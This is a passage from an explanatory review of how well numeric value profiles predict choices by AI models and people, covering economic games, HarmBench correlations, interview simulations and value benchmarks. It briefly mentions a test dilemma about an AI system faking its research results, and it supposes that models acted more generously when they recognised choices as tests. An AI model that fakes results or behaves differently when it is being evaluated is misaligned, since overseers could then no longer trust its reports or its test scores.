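In the one-off choices, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5 and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, their altruism was close to zero and their environmental weights were much lower. One of the games shows how much this matters. Each player has 10 tokens per round and can contribute any number of them. A contributed token returns $m$ tokens to the contributor and $k$ to the partner, where $m$ is less than 1 but $m + k$ is more than 1. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, contributing a token changes the part of the score in square brackets by

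$$(1-a)(m-1) + ak.$$

When $a$ is 0.5, this equals $(m + k - 1)/2$, which is always positive, so the model should contribute everything. When $a$ is 0, it equals $m - 1$, which is always negative, so the model should contribute nothing. A profile fitted to the one-off choices can therefore predict the opposite of what a model does in the game.

Even in the final round, where there is nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than the one-off choices predicted. Looking at that round alone was a check on whether poor planning had hidden the models' altruism, since a player may hold back tokens after misjudging the later rounds.

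The models could have shared, because they could contribute any number of tokens. It is less clear whether the earlier profile was wrong or the preferences it described didn't motivate them. They may have recognised the one-off choices as tests of generosity, or treated the games as contests to win. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* also compares models' value rankings across formats. According to Slama and colleagues, models in that study favoured personal values over protective ones more when they answered in their own words. A profile may accurately describe a model's choices in one format but not its choices in general.

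Weights fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others. The researchers gave the models 23 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment. They fitted each persona's preferences and decision habits in one game, then predicted its choices in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner given the persona's intended values.

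This consistency is encouraging, but some of it comes from the prompt, because the same persona instructions appeared in both games. The instructions also worked better in some games than in others. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.42 in one about using up a shared resource. A company that gives an AI agent written priorities could learn more about the agent's behaviour by watching it do a similar task than by giving it a questionnaire.

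### Predicting differences between models

A profile can also help predict which models will behave worse. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether to report another AI system that is faking its results while its research helps dying patients. Their method, LitmusValues, uses these choices to calculate a rating for each of 16 values.

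For 28 models, the researchers compared the ratings with published scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models help with harmful requests such as cybercrime. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. Six values had statistically significant correlations:

| Value | Correlation with safety on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
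| Sustainability | −0.55 |

The dilemmas did not involve people misusing AI, so this tests whether the ratings predict behaviour in a new setting. If we picked two of the models at random and guessed that the one with the higher privacy rating was safer, we would be right about two-thirds of the time. The six results are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because the ratings depend on each other: choosing one value in a dilemma means rejecting another. Many of the 28 models also come from the same few companies, and similar training may give them similar scores.

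The correlations are of little use for predicting what any one model will do. A company that trains its models carefully to refuse harmful requests may also train them to protect privacy, and the two behaviours would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Raising a model's privacy rating therefore might not make it any safer.

The correlations also don't show which harmful requests a model will refuse. To test that, researchers could give one model many requests that set privacy against care, and check whether its ratings predict which ones it helps with. Slama and colleagues used this kind of design to compare each model's behaviour across 72 entities. Each of their correlations describes a single model, so differences between companies can't explain it.

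## Weights compared with written descriptions and past examples

A profile can also predict badly because a few numbers leave out too much of what the analyst knew about the chooser. An analyst who has fifty of a kidney allocator's past decisions could reduce them to two weights, have an AI model summarise them in a paragraph, or give the model all fifty and ask it to predict the next one. Testing all three methods on the same unseen decisions shows how much predictive accuracy is lost by reducing the examples to weights or a paragraph.

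### From past ratings to a written profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used written descriptions of people's values to predict their ratings on questions where opinions differ, such as whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. An AI model called the encoder reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". Another model, the decoder, reads the description and a new item, then gives the probability of each possible rating. The paper calls these descriptions value profiles, but they have no numeric weights, and the researchers did not compare them with numeric profiles.

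They trained separate decoders to use the written profile, the past ratings themselves, demographics such as age and religion, or no information about the person. Half of the raters supplied the training data and the other half the test data. The researchers measured the information in a description by how much it raised the probability of the person's actual rating:

$$I = \text{average of } \log\frac{p(\text{actual rating, with the description})}{p(\text{actual rating, without it})}.$$

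Suppose the decoder always gives the actual rating a probability of 50% without a description, 65% with the past ratings and 61% with the written profile. The past ratings then provide log(0.65/0.50) = 0.26 units of information and the profile provides log(0.61/0.50) = 0.20, so the profile preserves about 76% of the information in the past ratings.

On the four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings, past ratings carried the most information, and the written profiles from the best encoder preserved over 70% of it. Demographics usually added little, except in a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was very informative and the written profiles did no better than demographics.

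The 70% is a share of what the decoder could learn from a limited number of ratings, not of everything a person values. Some of the loss comes from the encoder, since smaller encoders produced less useful profiles. In one of the four datasets, the researchers treated each value, right or duty in a collection of moral judgments as a separate rater, and these are probably easier to describe in words than a person is.

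For toxicity ratings, assigning each rater to one of just two profiles preserved 60% of the information in the past ratings. The profiles differed mainly in how sensitive the rater was to toxicity, which a single number could express. Sorensen and colleagues did not test such a number, but the result suggests that a numeric profile could do well when people differ mostly in one respect.

### Interviews and survey answers

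In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) included numeric answers in a similar comparison. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and behaviour, and a personality questionnaire. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 some of this information about a person and asked it to answer other survey questions as that person would.

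| Method | Accuracy on held-out survey questions |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with survey answers and the interview | 72.8% |
| Decision trees with survey answers and demographics | 72.6% |
| Smaller language model trained for the task, with survey answers and the interview | 75.2% |
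| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The survey answers were as useful as about 6,500 words of interview. Interviews helped more with questions about background, work and religion, while survey answers helped more with attitudes, so the two contained partly different information. But the survey supplied dozens of separate answers, so its success doesn't show that ten value scores would have been enough.

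The decision trees used no interview or language model, yet they were as accurate as Claude was when given every input. They had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to the same question. Claude had no such training, but it could attempt questions that nobody in the study had answered.

Shortening the interviews reduced accuracy only slightly, from 69.4% to 68.7% when Claude read bullet-point summaries instead of transcripts, and to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites 85% for the interview simulations, but that figure is not comparable with these because it divides accuracy by people's own consistency. A predictor that knew everyone's usual answers could do better than the 79.5% in the last row, as in the kidney studies, so that figure is not a strict upper limit.

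The extra information did not help Claude predict the participants' choices in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the survey and interview, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Long interviews about someone's life can evidently miss what determines their choices when money is at stake, just as a set of weights can.

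### Value scores and importance ratings

Short sets of scores have done much worse than long surveys at predicting individuals. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and then ranked the values that mattered to them in particular situations, such as a family dispute. When two of the questionnaire's ten values were relevant to a situation, a person's scores correctly predicted which one the person ranked higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

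One reason is that priorities changed with the topic. On average, people put conformity above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but self-direction far above conformity in questions about their own life choices. Another possible reason is that participants chose from many specific values, which an AI model then sorted into Schwartz's ten basic values. Sorting errors would make the questionnaire look less predictive than it is.

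Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared numbers with words more directly. They used data from 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI response, such as being factual or creative, on sliders from 0 to 100. These people then scored several AI models' responses to the same prompt. A model with the same weights for everyone correctly predicted which of two responses a person scored higher 65.8% of the time on held-out conversations. The researchers then tried to improve it:

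| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Let the sliders adjust the weights on features of the response | −0.23 |
| Use weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Use the person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use no personal information but a more flexible formula | +1.11 |

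Written comments did better than numbers here, but they produced only about one more correct prediction in every 770. Improving the model for everyone helped much more than adding any personal information.

People who rated a quality as more important on the sliders gave higher scores to AI models that other people perceived as strong on it. But answer length had the strongest association with the scores, and no slider covered it. People sometimes mentioned length in their written comments, and those who had asked for shorter answers gave it less weight in their scores. A slider for length might have captured the same preference.

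People also differed in how much weight they gave to length, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate individual weights reliably. Weights fitted separately to two halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. The shared weights avoided these estimation errors, much as equal weights did in the studies of expert judgment. Chen and colleagues also cite *PRISM-X* (2026), which invited 530 people from the same dataset back two years later and found only marginal gains from training AI models on individuals' preferences.

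### Predicting a person from the majority

A prediction can be fairly accurate without any information about the person. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and much else. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs.

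Another person's choice matched a given participant's choice 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice matched it about 66% of the time, or 68% when the model reasoned first. Participants made the same choice four weeks later 74% of the time.

GPT-5.4 predicted these people's choices better than another person's answers did because it answered more consistently and usually picked the more popular life, not because it knew them better. The researchers estimate that people answer at random 30% of the time and that, on average, 20% of them truly prefer the less popular life. Another person's answer is a poor guide because it may be random or reflect a minority preference. GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people truly preferred an estimated 86% of the time, or 92% with reasoning.

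These estimates also show how much a personal profile could add. Even if GPT-5.4 had known the majority's preferences perfectly, it would have agreed with a participant only about 69% of the time, given the small amount of randomness in its own answers. But if people answer at random 30% of the time, and half of those answers match their true preferences by chance, a predictor that knew each person's true preferences would be right about 85% of the time.

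Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving GPT-5.4 each participant's demographics and 0-to-10 ratings on eight questions, such as how important a long life was to them. This changed the model's choices but did not make them match the participants' choices meaningfully more often. The ratings may still contain useful information that GPT-5.4 did not use. Fitting weights that predict some participants' choices from their ratings, then testing those weights on other participants, would help settle this.

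The study provides another example of good predictions from the wrong weights. The researchers estimated how much income people and GPT-5.4 would trade for a longer life. GPT-5.4 predicted individual choices better with reasoning than without it, but with reasoning it valued longevity 126% more highly than people did. Without reasoning, it valued longevity 44% more highly, a difference that could be due to chance.

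### The value or the feature that came with it

Past examples can also mislead a predictor if a value always comes with some superficial feature. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested what AI models learn in this situation. In one set of examples, a user always chooses an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The final question reverses the styles, so the tool that avoids harm now uses informal language. A model that has learned the value predicts that the user will choose this tool, while one that has learned the style predicts the other.

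On average, nine AI models followed the value only 30% of the time. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. These results may not apply to current models, because the tested models include older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Choosing the formal tool is not strictly a mistake, because the examples support both explanations equally. In a check of the materials, people predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The benchmark therefore has no human score for the task the AI models faced. It does show that these models tended to follow the superficial feature when the examples fit both explanations, which is worrying in an assistant that acts on someone's behalf.

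Fitted weights do not solve this problem. Let $v$ be the difference between two options in the value and $f$ the difference in style, with each coded as 1 or −1:

$$\text{lead} = w_v v + w_f f.$$

In the examples, $v$ and $f$ are always equal, so the data only inform estimates of $w_v + w_f$. In the final question they have opposite signs, so the prediction depends on $w_v - w_f$, which the examples don't constrain. An analyst who recorded only the value would always predict the harm-avoiding tool, and one who recorded only the style would always predict the formal tool.

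But if the analyst records both, the two columns of data are identical, so the problem is easy to see. The analyst can then ask a question that separates them, as with the driver who avoided toll motorways. An AI model that reads the raw examples may pick one explanation without anyone noticing. A written profile can hide the same guess, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that their encoder may choose arbitrarily among several values that fit a person's ratings.

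### Inspecting and correcting a profile

A numeric profile can be worth using despite some loss of accuracy if people need to check it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built numeric profiles with readable labels. An AI model listed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs of films or moral dilemmas, then grouped the reasons into ten attributes, such as emotional depth or respect for tradition. The researchers located each attribute in the thousands of numbers that a language model uses to represent an option. They could then fit ten weights to a person's 20 choices.

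These profiles predicted held-out choices better than profiles built from ten random combinations of the same numbers, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as profiles built from the ten combinations that captured the most variation between options, so using readable labels did not reduce accuracy compared with that standard method. The researchers did not compare the profiles with written ones.

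Other participants could correct the program as it learned. After each choice, it showed them its guesses about their reasons, such as a love of emotional depth. Rejecting wrong guesses raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not help for films. Letting people change the strength of each guess added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Corrections helped most when the program had seen few choices. The participants who rejected guesses about films preferred the corrected profiles even though these predicted no better, so a user's approval is weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

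People can read and edit written profiles too. To check that the words affected the predictions sensibly, Sorensen and colleagues gave an AI model two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings, and asked it to match them. It did so correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. But the effect of an edit is harder to work out than with weights. Doubling the allocator's weight for dependents from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4 points per dependent to every patient's score. To find out the effect of changing "cares about dependents" to "cares a great deal about dependents", someone has to run the decoder.

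Numbers also make it easier to compare people, provided the weights use the same attributes and units. Two allocators might trade years of life for dependents at very different rates, while their written profiles both mention only a concern for families. But any readable profile may expose values that the person would rather keep private.

Numeric profiles can also need little data from each new person if researchers first learn good attributes from many others. In both *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and *FaST* (2025), the attributes stay fixed for a new user and the program learns only their weights. Even this can take more choices than a user has made, as in the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed. A written profile can start from a single sentence, such as a request for shorter answers, because the language model can already interpret it.

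Some systems combine weights with written descriptions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start with a user's scores on 19 values. For each request for advice, an AI model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program multiplies that rating by the user's score for the value. It then describes the two highest-ranked values in the prompt. The resulting advice reflected users' priorities better than advice from a prompt that described all 19. The researchers were not trying to predict users' choices, so the result doesn't show that the method could predict them.

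An analyst can also use the past examples to check the weights. In the Moral Machine research, comparing a neural network with a weighted sum revealed dilemmas where the weights were badly wrong. To check a kidney allocator's weights, the analyst could compare the weighted sum's predictions with those of an AI model that has read all fifty past decisions. Where the predictions differ, the analyst can show the allocator the case and ask what the weights leave out.
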